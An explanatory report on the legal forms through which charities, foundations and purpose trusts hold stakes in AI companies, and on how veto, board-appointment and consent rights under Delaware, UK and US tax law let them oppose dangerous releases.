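# How mission-driven organisations hold stakes in commercial AI companies, and what those stakes let them oppose

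## The legal forms a stake can take

Mission-driven organisations hold stakes in some companies that build or sell artificial intelligence. These organisations include charities, foundations, purpose trusts and public benefit corporations, whose founding documents bind them to a purpose beyond profit. A stake is any lasting legal position in a company: shares, a partnership interest, a special voting share, or a warrant (a right to receive or buy shares later). Some holders want income for their other work, while others think AI could do great harm and want some say over the company that builds it.

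A charity that owns part of an AI company may want to stop the company from releasing a system the charity thinks is dangerous. Its power to do so depends more on the rights attached to its stake than on the stake's size. An investor with 40% of the shares may have no say, while a foundation with 5% may choose most of the board. These rights depend on the venture's legal form and on what its founders and investors agreed in writing. Much of the relevant law is that of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, though Denmark and the United Kingdom have legal forms of their own.

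### Rights that come together or apart

A share in a small firm usually gives its owner both a claim on the profits and a vote, but a corporation can separate the two. Under the Delaware Code, a corporation's charter (its founding document, formally the certificate of incorporation) sets out the powers, preferences and limits of each class of shares, so a corporation can issue non-voting shares that receive profits and voting shares that receive almost none.

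An economic right is a claim on profits or on the proceeds of a sale. Ordinary votes let shareholders elect directors and approve a few large changes, mainly mergers and changes to the charter. An appointment right is the power to choose and remove some or all of the directors without the other shareholders' agreement. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter allows a charter to give one class of shares the right to elect one or more directors, and to give those directors more votes each than other directors. Only that class can then remove them without cause.

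A consent right lets its holder veto certain listed decisions. It can sit in the charter or in a contract between the company and a shareholder. In February 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery, the trial court for company disputes, struck down parts of a contract that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company vetoes over its board. The legislature responded that year by adding a paragraph to the *Powers* subchapter of the Delaware Code. It allows a corporation to promise a shareholder that it will take certain actions only with that shareholder's consent, as long as the promise does not conflict with the charter or with anything state law would forbid in a charter.

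In January 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the challenge came too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). The plaintiff had waited nearly ten years, and according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the court did not decide whether the vetoes were valid. A charity with a contractual veto therefore relies on the 2024 statute, without a Supreme Court ruling in Moelis to support it.

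Information rights let a holder see documents or learn of decisions in advance. These rights alone don't let it block a decision, but a holder who first learns of a release on the day it happens has no time to use any other right. A holder may also have a separate contract with the company as its lender, licensor, supplier or customer, and that contract need not depend on owning shares.

### Ways to oppose a decision

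A holder who objects can try one or more of the following:

- Vote against it. This works only on matters that go to shareholders, and only with enough votes.
- Veto it, if the decision is on the list in the consent right. A veto over new share issues does not reach a product release.
- Replace directors, and hope that the new ones decide differently.
- Sue. A court can stop an act that breaches a contract, the charter or the directors' duties. Any shareholder may also ask a Delaware court to stop an act that lies beyond the corporation's powers, and the state's Attorney General may sue to stop unauthorised business, under the Delaware Code. Most charters permit any lawful business, however, so this helps only where the founders wrote a real prohibition into the charter.
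- End a contract. A charity that supplies money, data or computing may be able to stop supplying it, if the terms allow.
- Sell the stake.

In *The Fundamental Rights of the Shareholder*, Velasco ranks the rights to sell shares and to elect directors above all of a shareholder's other rights. That seems right for an investor who fears a loss, but the right to sell is much less useful to a charity that fears a dangerous release. Selling its shares doesn't stop the release, and the buyer may care less about safety than the charity did.

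### The forms

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the board of directors manages the business. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but do not owe the company's debts. A charter can move some of the board's powers to another person or body, conceivably a safety council, but under the Delaware Code whoever receives the powers also takes on the board's corresponding duties. This form gives a mission weak protection. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta shareholder argued that directors should manage a company for the good of the whole economy, since diversified investors own shares across it. The court dismissed the suit in 2024. Founders can still write a mission into the charter, but it is uncertain whether directors could lawfully give up a lot of shareholder value for it.

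A public benefit corporation (PBC) has the same kind of board, shares and limited liability as an ordinary corporation, but its directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns.

A limited partnership has two kinds of partner. The general partner manages the business and is liable for its debts. Limited partners risk only the money they put in, but they mostly stay out of management, and one who takes control can lose that protection. A charity that joins as a limited partner therefore gets an economic right and little else. To have control, it has to be the general partner, usually through a limited-liability subsidiary so that the charity itself isn't liable for the partnership's debts.

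The limited liability company, or LLC, is the most flexible of the American forms. Its members are not liable for its debts, and their agreement sets almost everything else, including who manages the company and what duties the managers owe. Delaware lets the agreement remove fiduciary duties (the legal duties to act loyally and carefully for others), but not the basic contractual duty of good faith. Depending on the agreement, a charity that holds a stake in an LLC may have a manager who must put safety first, or one who owes the charity almost no duties.

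A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries. It can hold a special share that elects directors and has almost no economic value. Anthropic uses this form. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the original design, which the three helped draft as the company's outside lawyers. The trustees choose their own successors. They receive advance notice of certain key board actions and can request information, which the company may withhold on some grounds, such as customer confidentiality. Because there are no beneficiaries with an obvious interest in suing the trustees, the design lets the company enforce the trust, along with groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. It also lets a supermajority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Such a trust's ability to withstand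 pressure from determined investors depends heavily on the size of the supermajority required.

Danish-style foundations go further, because the foundation itself has no owners. A founder gives it a company, or the controlling shares in one, and cannot take the gift back. The foundation's board then votes the shares for the purpose in its statutes, and a public authority supervises it and must approve any change of purpose. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, probably the best-known case, holds through a subsidiary a little over a quarter of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk and about three quarters of the votes. Nobody can buy the foundation. But most of its wealth may sit in the one company it oversees, which makes opposing that company expensive. (An American private foundation would find the form hard to copy, because federal law taxes what it calls excess business holdings.)

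The United Kingdom has two relevant forms. A company limited by guarantee has no shares. Each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails, and the directors run it within the purposes set out in its constitution. Many British charities take this form. Because such a company cannot sell shares, it more often holds a stake in another company than offers one in itself. A community interest company can issue shares, but a statutory asset lock keeps its assets for the benefit of the community, a regulator oversees it, and dividends to ordinary investors cannot exceed 35% of distributable profits. These strong restrictions are probably one reason investors with billions to place would look elsewhere.

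| Form | Who manages | Who owes the debts | How founders can lock in a purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation (Delaware) | Board of directors | The company | A charter clause that only a very large vote can change; directors still answer for shareholder value |
| Public benefit corporation (Delaware) | Board of directors, with a duty to balance | The company | The benefit stated in the charter; a bare majority of votes can approve deleting it unless the charter demands more |
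| Limited partnership | General partner | The partnership and the general partner; limited partners risk only what they put in | The partnership agreement, with a mission-driven general partner |
| Limited liability company | Members or a manager, as the agreement provides | The company | The agreement, if no one can amend it without the charity |
| Purpose trust with a special share | Trustees run the trust; the company's board runs the company | The company | The trust's purpose and its appointment right, as far as the amendment rules protect them |
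| Danish-style foundation | The foundation's board runs the foundation; the company's board runs the company | The company; the foundation can lose its investment | No owners, and a public authority that must approve a change of purpose |
| Company limited by guarantee (UK) | Directors | The company; each member owes the small sum it promised | The objects clause; a charity also needs its regulator's consent to change its objects |
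| Community interest company (UK) | Directors | The company | Asset lock, dividend cap and regulator |

### How a public benefit corporation works

Delaware's rules for this form are in a short subchapter of the Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*. When managing the company, the board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the charter. The statute assigns no weights to these. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

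The test for whether directors have met their balancing duty is very lenient. Directors are safe if they hold back a profitable model because the safety team is worried, and very likely safe if they read the same team's report, decide that the good outweighs the risk, and release the model. The duty works mostly as a permission. It lets a board turn down money without fear of its shareholders, but a board that chooses not to has little to fear from anybody. Owning shares in the company does not on its own give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of the rules that shield directors from damages and legal costs. Founders who want a stricter duty can write one into the charter.

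Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a private company worth $10 billion, with all shares worth the same, the plaintiffs need $200 million worth of shares. If that company lists at the same value, they need only $2 million worth, or 0.02%. Non-voting shares count towards the threshold, so an investor with enough of them can sue, but a trust that owns only one special share generally cannot.

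Members of the public have no such claim, even if they think the board has balanced the competing interests badly. A director of a PBC owes no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the stated benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by a product can still sue under ordinary injury law. The statute doesn't explain this limit. One possible reason is that if a company's stated benefit is the good of humanity, such a duty would give everyone standing to sue, including people who want the product released tomorrow and people who want it destroyed. As a result of the limit, enforcement rests with large shareholders, who often have the most to gain from a release. The company must report on how well it has promoted its benefit at least once every two years, but only to shareholders unless its charter or bylaws require publication.

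Dropping the purpose altogether now requires a board resolution, then the approval of a majority of the outstanding voting stock. An older text of the law, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 363*, required the approval of two thirds of the voting stock. The current Delaware Code has no such rule, so the normal procedure in its subchapter *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* applies. Founders can restore the protection by writing a larger vote requirement into the charter, which shareholders can remove only by the same larger vote.

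### Directors whom a charity appoints

Under Delaware law, directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and to all its shareholders as one body, whoever appointed them. The courts therefore do not regard a director appointed by a charity as the charity's representative. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster applied this rule in three rulings in the spring of 2026, which Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) covers together.

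In the first, *Guilbeau v. Footprint*, investors with Class A preferred shares had the right to a director of their own. As they told it, that director voted with the rest of the board for one financing after another, until the Class A holders had lost their protections and their board seat. The company's own figures, in the opinion on the Delaware Courts website, showed that in a sale at $1.2 billion every other class would come out whole and Class A would get back 4% of its investment. The investors argued that their agreement implied a duty on the Class A director to act in their interest, or at least to vote against deals that harmed them. Laster found no such implied term even conceivable. (He dealt with their separate claims for breach of fiduciary duty in a later decision, and some of those survived.)

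*Zync v. Porsche* concerned the opposite problem. An employee of the investor sat on the company's three-person board. The company alleged that he would not act on urgently needed financing without his employer's approval, and that it eventually had to shut down. Laster let the claims proceed. The director owed loyalty to both his employer and the company, and serving his employer at the company's expense may be a breach. An investor that gives such instructions may also be liable, even if it has a contractual veto, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Finds Potential Liability for Blocking Company Financings Despite Contractual Veto Rights*.

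Directors may still talk to the people who chose them. In *DSM v. Demoulas*, a chief executive's sisters had appointed three outside directors to a board of five, and those three removed him, some after consulting the sisters. After a trial, Judge Laster upheld the removal because the directors had deliberated for themselves and acted in good faith for the company.

So a charity does best to appoint directors who already share its concern and let them vote independently. How they can act on that concern depends on the company's legal form. In an ordinary corporation, a director who opposes a dangerous release must give a reason based on the company's own interests, such as the risk of lawsuits, regulatory action or lost customers. In a PBC, the director can cite the danger to the people at risk. An appointment right and the PBC form are therefore much more useful together than either is alone.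 If a charity wants to be certain of blocking a particular step, holding a veto itself is safer than relying on a sympathetic director. Mayer Brown also thinks it is typically better for a shareholder to hold such rights directly.

### A fund with 40% against a foundation with 5%

A hypothetical Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) has 100 ordinary shares. A fund owns 40 of them, without votes. A foundation owns 5 voting shares and one special share, whose only power is to elect three of the five directors. Founders, staff and other investors own the remaining 55 ordinary shares, all with votes. The ordinary voting shares elect the other two directors, and the foundation has 5 of those 60 votes, or 8.3%. The charter has no other unusual terms.

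If the company wants to release a new product, shareholders get no vote, because releases are ordinary business for the board. Officers often settle releases among themselves, so the foundation's three directors first have to make sure the question reaches the board. If all three oppose the release, they can block it by three votes to two, even though the fund owns eight times as much of the company as the foundation does. But if one of them decides the release is safe enough, it goes ahead by the same margin. The foundation can replace that director without giving a reason, though perhaps only after the product is out. If the release is blocked, the fund has enough shares to sue, arguing that the board gave too little weight to shareholders' financial interests, but its chances look poor if the directors were informed and disinterested.

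Next, a buyer offers $10 billion for the company through a merger. The Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* subchapter requires a board resolution and then approval by a majority of the voting stock, here 31 of 60 votes. The foundation's directors can block the merger by refusing the resolution, but to force a sale through, the foundation would need 26 votes besides its own 5. The fund gets at least 20 days' notice of any shareholder meeting on the merger, but no vote. If the price is spread evenly over the shares, a refusal means the foundation would forgo $500 million and the fund $4 billion. The buyer could instead bypass the board and buy shares directly from their holders. Even if it bought 95 of the 100 shares, the foundation's special share would still elect three of the five directors.

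Changing the charter takes a board resolution and 31 votes. If the change would harm the powers or special rights of one class of shares, that class must also approve it in a separate vote, even if its shares normally carry no vote. The foundation therefore has two chances to stop shareholders from abolishing the special share, first through its directors on the board and then as the only voter in the class vote. The same rule gives the fund its one veto, since a change that cut the special rights of its class would need the votes of 21 of the class's 40 shares. Deleting the public benefit from the charter would not trigger that veto, though the foundation's directors could refuse to propose it. The foundation cannot write a stricter safety promise into the charter on its own, because it is again 26 votes short.

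This protection has a gap, because a merger can also rewrite a charter and the merger rules don't require a separate class vote. The foundation can block such a merger if it appoints three of the five directors. But if it appointed only two, the other three could approve a merger with an empty shell company, find 31 votes, and remove the special share, unless the charter extended the class vote to mergers.

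## What an owner risks by interfering

Delaware law today mostly does not require investors to stay out of a business to keep their limited liability, the legal cap on what they can lose. Shareholders in a corporation have never had to. Such a requirement would be a serious problem for a charity that bought its stake in order to object to dangerous decisions. Investors often hear that it exists, and that advice fits an old rule about limited partnerships fairly well.

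Suppose a charity has put $20 million into a venture that owns data centres and leases them to AI developers. The venture has $250 million of assets, including the charity's money, and $400 million of debts. It is about to sign a lease with a customer the charity considers unsafe. If the venture failed and its assets sold for their full value, its creditors would still be $150 million short. The charity's legal position decides whether it has to make up that shortfall and whether it can stop the lease.

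### The general partner

A charity that is the general partner runs the venture, so it can refuse to sign. But it also owes the venture's debts. Under the Delaware Code's *General Partners* subchapter, creditors normally have to pursue the venture's assets first. They can turn to the charity's own assets if a judgment against the venture has gone unpaid, the venture is in bankruptcy, or a court finds that the venture clearly has too little to pay them. The charity would then lose its $20 million and owe up to $150 million more. In a forced sale, the data centres might fetch only half their stated value, which would increase the shortfall to $275 million.

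This liability also makes it riskier to refuse the lease. If the venture needs the rent to repay its lenders, turning the customer away makes failure more likely, and the general partner is liable for the debts the venture can't repay. The general partner, which has the most power to refuse, therefore also stands to lose the most. It owes fiduciary duties to the other partners as well, unless the partnership agreement limits those duties, and the other partners may complain that the charity put its mission ahead of their money.

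A general partner may delegate its management powers, even irrevocably, but it remains the general partner. A charity that did so would still owe the partnership's debts but could no longer refuse the lease.

The usual solution is for the charity to make a limited-liability subsidiary the general partner and hold its own $20 million interest as a limited partner. Two legal entities must hold these roles, because anyone who is both a general and a limited partner has a general partner's liabilities. The charity can then control the venture while risking its $20 million and whatever it has put into the subsidiary. But it may still owe duties to the other partners. Since the 1991 ruling *In re USACafes*, Delaware courts have held that those who control a general partner can themselves owe the partnership a duty of loyalty, so the agreement should cover the charity's duties as well as the subsidiary's.

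Two other arrangements can reduce the exposure. Lenders can agree in the loan contract to seek repayment only from the venture's assets. Delaware also lets a partnership register as a limited liability limited partnership, in which the general partner is not liable for the venture's debts either.

### Limited partners and the control rule

The advice to stay silent comes from older American statutes, under which a limited partner who helped control the business became liable for its debts. In *Holzman v. De Escamilla* (1948), a California court held two limited partners in a farming business liable on this basis. They had helped decide which crops to plant, sometimes against the general partner's wishes, and he could not withdraw money from the farm's bank account without a signature from one of them.

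Delaware has kept the rule but greatly narrowed it. Under section 17-303 of the Delaware Code, a limited partner who takes part in control is liable only to people who do business with the partnership and reasonably believe, because of the limited partner's own conduct, that it is a general partner. A passer-by injured at the data centre couldn't use this rule against the charity, because they did no business with the partnership. A bank that lent before the charity did anything couldn't either, because it can't have relied on the charity's conduct. A bank that had read the partnership agreement would struggle to show that it reasonably mistook the charity for a general partner.

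The section also lists acts that do not count as taking part in control. A limited partner may advise the general partner on any matter, and may propose, approve or disapprove any action, "by voting or otherwise", including in the partnership's ordinary business. It may sit on a committee, lend to the partnership or work for it. The section also names specific matters it may vote on, including new debt, a change in the nature of the business, the removal of the general partner, and the sale or lease of any asset. The statute therefore expressly protects a vote against a lease. If the customer were buying computing as a service instead, the general wording would still cover the vote. The limited partner may use these powers as often as it likes, and other acts may also be safe because the list is not exhaustive.

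A charity with a consent right over leases can therefore veto this one and lose no more than its $20 million. The general partner has to cover the $150 million shortfall.

But section 17-303 only protects limited partners from liability. It doesn't give them the powers it lists. Limited partners can vote only on matters that the statute or an agreement gives them, or that the general partner chooses to put to them. The protection covers even attempts to use a power the limited partner doesn't have, so a charity without a consent right could order the general partner to drop the lease without becoming liable to creditors under the section, but the general partner could ignore the order.

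So the charity has to negotiate a consent right before it invests. The clause should cover any contract to supply computing to a customer, whatever the parties call it, and require notice before the general partner signs. The charity can't rely on its statutory right to information, because the general partner may withhold trade secrets and anything whose disclosure it believes in good faith could damage the business. The names of prospective customers could easily qualify.

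The charity's consent right also needs protection against amendment. If a partnership agreement doesn't set out how to amend it, every partner must approve a change. But an agreement may allow amendments without any limited partner's vote, and a merger can sometimes change it too. The charity should therefore insist that nobody can change or remove its consent right without its approval, including through a merger.

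The charity takes a greater risk if it has no veto and approaches the customer itself. As long as it says that it is a limited partner and that it opposes the lease, section 17-303 gives the customer no claim. But it might instead introduce itself as the partner in charge and promise the customer $10 million from the venture for walking away. If the customer agrees and the venture never pays, the customer may be able to recover the money from the charity, bringing the charity's total loss to $30 million. The charity could reply that the statute's list is broad enough to cover even this conduct, but the customer might still sue it for misrepresenting its authority. The lenders would have no new claim, because they did not rely on anything the charity told the customer.

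The venture might also sue a charity for interfering with a contract if the charity persuades a customer to break a signed lease. The charity faces this risk whatever kind of stake it holds.

### New York, Minnesota and the United Kingdom

The control rule differs from place to place. New York still has it, as the New York State Senate's *Liability to third parties* (2014) shows. The Uniform Limited Partnership Act of 2001, a model law that American states can adopt, dropped it. Aaron Hall's *Limited Partnerships* quotes Minnesota's version, which protects a limited partner "even if the limited partner participates in the management and control". Limited partners in Minnesota still usually leave the business to the general partner.

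The United Kingdom is much stricter. Under the Limited Partnerships Act 1907, a limited partner who takes part in management is liable, as a general partner would be, for all the debts the firm incurs during that time, even if its creditors knew it was only a limited partner. Suppose the venture is an ordinary British limited partnership and borrowed $60 million of its $400 million while the charity was vetting every customer. If that vetting counts as management, the charity could owe the whole $60 million. The Act allows a limited partner to inspect the books and advise the other partners. It is uncertain whether a veto over individual leases goes beyond advice, but a cautious lawyer would assume that it does.

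In 2017 the UK created an exception for private fund limited partnerships. Its list of permitted acts is much like Delaware's and includes approving or rejecting actions the general partner proposes. To qualify, a partnership needs a written agreement and must be a collective investment scheme, the British legal category for pooled investments. A venture that runs data centres as a business of its own may not qualify, so a charity that wants a veto over one would do better to hold its stake through a company.

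### Members of an LLC

LLCs have no control rule. The Delaware Code's *Liability to third parties* (2023) protects both members and managers from liability for the company's debts unless they agree to take them on. If the charity were the venture's only manager, it could refuse the lease, as a general partner could, and still lose no more than its $20 million if the venture failed.

The remaining risk is a legal claim from the other owners. If the operating agreement doesn't address duties, Delaware courts apply corporate law's duties of loyalty and care to the managers, according to Weil's *Contractually Reimposing Fiduciary Duties in an LLC Operating Agreement*. A charity that turned away a profitable customer for the sake of its mission could then face a claim that it had served its own purposes at the company's expense.

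An agreement that removes these duties must be "plain and unambiguous". The Court of Chancery applied that standard in the Cadira litigation of 2021, according to Morris James' *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties*. Weil warns that a careless clause elsewhere in the agreement can bring the duties back. Limited partnerships have almost the same freedom. The Delaware Code's *Construction and application of chapter and partnership agreement* lets partners expand, restrict or eliminate any duty they owe each other, except the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. They also cannot excuse a bad-faith breach of that covenant.

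The implied covenant stops a party from using the contract in bad faith to defeat what everyone had evidently agreed. If the agreement lets the charity refuse customers on safety grounds, the charity can refuse one it honestly thinks unsafe. But it would risk breaching the covenant if it blocked harmless leases until its partners gave it a larger share of the profits. A good clause lets the charity decide in its sole discretion and put its mission ahead of the company's returns, and frees it from any fiduciary duty to the other members when it does so.

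A waiver of fiduciary duties frees the other owners too, which can hurt the charity. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware LLC Parties Cannot Bypass Fiduciary Waivers via Implied Covenant* (2026) describes a case in which investors in an LLC lost their tag-along rights, which would have let them sell alongside a larger owner. The LLC agreement allowed amendments that harmed one class of members more than others if that class consented, and it let people affiliated with Warburg, the private equity firm, act purely in their own interest. The court refused to add an implied term against bargaining the tag-along rights away, and warned against turning the implied covenant into a "fiduciary substitute". A charity could lose its veto in the same way if the veto belongs to a class it shares with a larger investor, so it should hold the veto in its own name or in a class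 of its own.

### Shareholders who control a company

If the venture is a corporation, the charity can attend every meeting and vote against every proposal without becoming liable for the corporation's debts. Ordinary shareholders also owe each other no fiduciary duties and can vote as they please. But courts hold a controlling shareholder to a duty of loyalty, because it could use the company to enrich itself at the minority's expense.

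Before 2025, Delaware judges decided case by case who had control. In 2018 the Court of Chancery let a suit against Elon Musk go ahead on the theory that he controlled Tesla with 22.1% of its shares. The legislature replaced this approach in March 2025 with a definition in section 144 of the Delaware Code. A person (counting affiliates) is a controlling stockholder for the purposes of that section if it meets any of these tests:

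- It holds a majority of the votes for the board generally, or for directors who together have a majority of the board's votes.
- It has a right, by contract or otherwise, to put people of its own choosing into a majority of board seats.
- It holds at least a third of the votes and can exercise managerial authority over the business, which together give it power equivalent to a majority holder's.

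None of the three tests depends on share of ownership. The foundation in the earlier example, with 5% of the shares and the right to elect three of five directors, is a controlling stockholder, while the fund with 40% and no votes is not. A charity with $20 million invested in the computing venture, one board seat and a veto over leases is not a controlling stockholder either, unless it also has at least a third of the votes.

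Being a controlling shareholder matters most in deals that give the controller something the other shareholders don't get, such as a sale of its own property to the company. The controller is protected if the deal is fair, if disinterested shareholders approve it by a majority of the votes they cast, or if an informed committee of at least two disinterested directors approves it in good faith and without gross negligence. If the deal takes the company private, the controller needs both approvals unless the deal is fair.

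Refusing to lease a data centre to an unrelated party hardly looks like a deal of this kind. The definition covers a "financial or other benefit", however, so a co-owner could argue that progress on the charity's mission is such a benefit. The argument seems weak, because it would make almost every decision by a mission-driven controller a conflict of interest, but the statute doesn't rule it out.

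The 2025 amendments also limit a controller's liability for damages to cases of disloyalty, bad faith, intentional wrongdoing or an improper personal benefit. The controlling shareholder in *In re Sears Hometown*, which Judge Laster decided in 2024, thought a proposed liquidation would destroy value, so he removed two directors and changed the bylaws to prevent it. Laster held that a controller who uses its votes to change a company's course must not harm the company intentionally or through gross negligence, and that this one had met the standard, though he lost on the price of the buyout that followed. Since the amendments, gross negligence alone no longer leads to damages against a controller, so it should owe nothing for an honest but careless refusal.

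### How the courts have treated the 2025 rules

Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the amendments on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The deal in dispute was typical of those the new rules are meant for. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025), which referred the constitutional questions, explained that the energy company Clearway had bought assets from its majority shareholder and that a committee of independent directors had approved the purchase without a shareholder vote.

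In June 2026, Vice Chancellor Lori Will first interpreted Delaware's new rules on independent directors in *Ayers v. Foley* (Duane Morris' *Court of Chancery Provides First Interpretation of DGCL Section 144(d)(2)*). If the board of a listed company finds that a director meets the stock exchange's tests of independence, a plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) reports that Will applied this presumption broadly, not only to section 144. The presumption helps a charity that appoints directors. Under the statute, being chosen by an interested party is also not, by itself, evidence that a director is biased.

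The protection has limits. In *Dodiya v. Franklin*, decided in August 2026, Will refused at an early stage to apply the safe harbours for directors' conflicts, because the board might have been grossly negligent and the shareholders might have been uninformed when they voted. *Takeover Statutes* (2026), on the DealLawyers blog, predicts that the ruling will matter little for ordinary sales because the facts were so extreme, with a conflicted chief executive accused of leaking information. The court still dismissed the claims against most of the directors because the company's charter shielded them from damages, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026).

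None of these disputes depended on the meaning of "managerial authority", which JD Supra's *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court* expects to cause argument. A charity with 35% of the votes and vetoes over customers, budgets and senior hires might have managerial authority, but with 30% and the same vetoes it could not be a controlling stockholder under this test. A charity that wants wide vetoes without a controller's duties should probably stay below a third of the votes.

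### A board seat and a contractual veto

A single board seat gives the charity much less power over the lease than a consent right does. On a board of five, its director has one vote and cannot simply cast it on the charity's instructions. The director could still persuade two colleagues, and a careful safety assessment would help. It would also protect the directors who accept it, because directors may rely in good faith on reports from experts and staff.

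The venture's debts make the director's position harder. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that creditors of an insolvent corporation can sue its directors on the company's behalf, though it held in 2011 that creditors of an LLC cannot. Lenders who are $150 million short might well sue after a corporation's board turns away a paying customer, but directors who made an informed and honest decision would have a good defence. A corporation may promise to cover its directors' legal costs, but that promise is worth little if the company can't pay its lenders, so the charity should insist that the company buys insurance for the directors.

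A contractual veto avoids most of these problems. Section 122(18), added in 2024 to cover shareholder agreements, lets the board decide what the company must receive in return, so even a small shareholder can bargain for a veto. If the company signs the lease anyway, the charity has whatever remedies the contract's governing law provides. Damages would be nearly useless because the charity's objection is not about money, so the contract needs a term in which the company accepts that a court may order it not to proceed.

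The Moelis decision also makes older vetoes somewhat safer. Under the Court of Chancery's earlier rulings, a veto that took too much power from the board was incurably void, so even a very late challenge could succeed. The Supreme Court held that the Moelis agreement was voidable instead, because the company could lawfully have achieved the same result in other ways, such as by amending its charter (Reed Smith's *Moelis reversed stockholders agreement adopted in violation of DGCL was voidable*). A shareholder who waits too long can therefore lose the right to challenge such an agreement.

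How the charity uses its veto also matters. In 2018 Laster found that an investor in the software company Basho had taken control of it by blocking other sources of finance until the company had to accept the investor's terms. Refusing one customer for safety reasons is very different, but a charity would come much closer to what that investor did if it vetoed every customer until the venture ran out of money and then offered to buy it cheaply.

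### Whether limited liability requires silence

The table compares the charity's positions under Delaware law if the venture fails with debts that exceed its assets by $150 million. It leaves out damages for breach of duty or contract, which any of these owners could face.

| The charity's position | Most it can lose | Power over the lease |
|---|---|---|
| General partner | $170 million | Can refuse to sign |
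| Limited partner that owns the general partner | $20 million, plus what it put into the subsidiary | Can refuse through the subsidiary |
| Limited partner with a consent right | $20 million | Can veto it, if the clause covers it |
| Limited partner that poses as general partner to the customer | $30 million, if the customer wins its $10 million claim | None beyond persuasion |
| LLC member | $20 million | Can refuse as manager; otherwise depends on the agreement |
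| Shareholder with a board seat | $20 million | One vote on the board; a veto only by contract or charter |

A limited partner must stay silent to keep its limited liability in an ordinary British limited partnership, or in Delaware if it lets outsiders think it is in charge. In the other cases in the table, limited liability makes objecting less risky. The limited partner with a consent right can refuse the lease knowing that its investment loss stops at $20 million, even if the refusal ruins the venture. The general partner has to consider another $150 million in possible losses before it refuses.

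A limited partner with no consent right also keeps its protection if it speaks up, but the general partner can sign the lease anyway because the limited partner didn't obtain a veto when it invested. A veto may be hard to get later, when the venture already has the limited partner's money.

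## Hospital joint ventures and the control a charity must keep

In Delaware, a limited partner can veto a data centre lease without becoming liable for the partnership's debts. But if the partner is an American charity and the partnership is most of what it does, a veto may not be enough to keep its tax exemption. Charities exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code pay no federal tax on most of their income, and their donors can deduct gifts. In return, they must operate for charitable purposes rather than private profit. Most of the law on charities sharing a business with profit-seeking partners comes from 1990s hospital deals, and it applies equally to a charity in an AI venture.

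### Two hospitals in Revenue Ruling 98-15

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often gives guidance by inventing a set of facts and explaining how it would treat them. In Revenue Ruling 98-15, the IRS (1998) described two charities that needed money for their hospitals. Each put its hospital and all its other operating assets into an LLC with a for-profit hospital company. In return, it took a share of the LLC equal in value to its contribution, and it planned to spend its distributions on grants for local health.

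One charity that kept its tax exemption chose three of its LLC's five directors. Those three could decide budgets, distributions, senior appointments, large contracts, changes in services and the renewal of the management contract without the company's support. The LLC's governing documents required the directors to put the community's health ahead of profit when the two conflicted, and neither owner could amend the documents alone. An unrelated firm managed the hospital on a five-year contract that could be renewed only if both sides agreed.

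The other charity lost its exemption. The three directors it chose, out of six, could block a budget or an unusually large contract, but they couldn't start anything without a vote from the company's side. A subsidiary of the company managed the hospital, signed most contracts without asking the board, and could renew its own five-year term at will. The charity had also agreed in advance to accept a chief executive and a finance chief who had worked for the company. Nothing in the documents put charitable purposes first. The IRS concluded that the hospital could turn away poor patients, and that the charity could not make it offer a new service the community needed.

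The IRS changed several facts at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one mattered. A charity with half the board seats, an independent manager and a binding charitable purpose would fall between the two cases.

Few for-profit partners seem to have wanted the arrangement the IRS approved. California Healthline's *Hospital Joint Ventures* reported that nobody had yet found a whole-hospital venture that complied with the ruling, and that several had collapsed. One was between the hospital chain Columbia/HCA and the Arlington Health Foundation in Virginia. Berger writes in *Rev. Rul. 98-15's impact* that the two had agreed beforehand to dissolve it if they couldn't get IRS approval. A charity entering an AI venture could ask for the same term.

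### Redlands: a charity that could only block

Redlands Surgical Services was a California charity whose only activity was its part in an outpatient surgery centre. It and a subsidiary of Surgical Care Affiliates (SCA), a for-profit chain, had equal votes in the partnership that controlled the centre. Each chose two of the four managing directors, and any deadlock went to an arbitration panel that had no instruction to consider charitable aims. Another SCA company managed the centre for 6% of the centre's gross revenue, under a contract that ran for at least 15 years. The manager alone could extend the contract twice, by five years each time.

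In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1999), Judge Thornton denied the charity a tax exemption even though it had blocked several proposals to expand what the surgery centre did. The charity could not introduce a service, change prices or dismiss the manager without a vote from the side of its partner, SCA, and its vetoes gave it no control over how the centre did its existing work. The centre gave no free care, and patients on California's health programme for the poor accounted for 0.8% of its procedures. The charity's parent had also signed a non-compete clause that stopped the affiliated hospital from expanding its own outpatient surgery.

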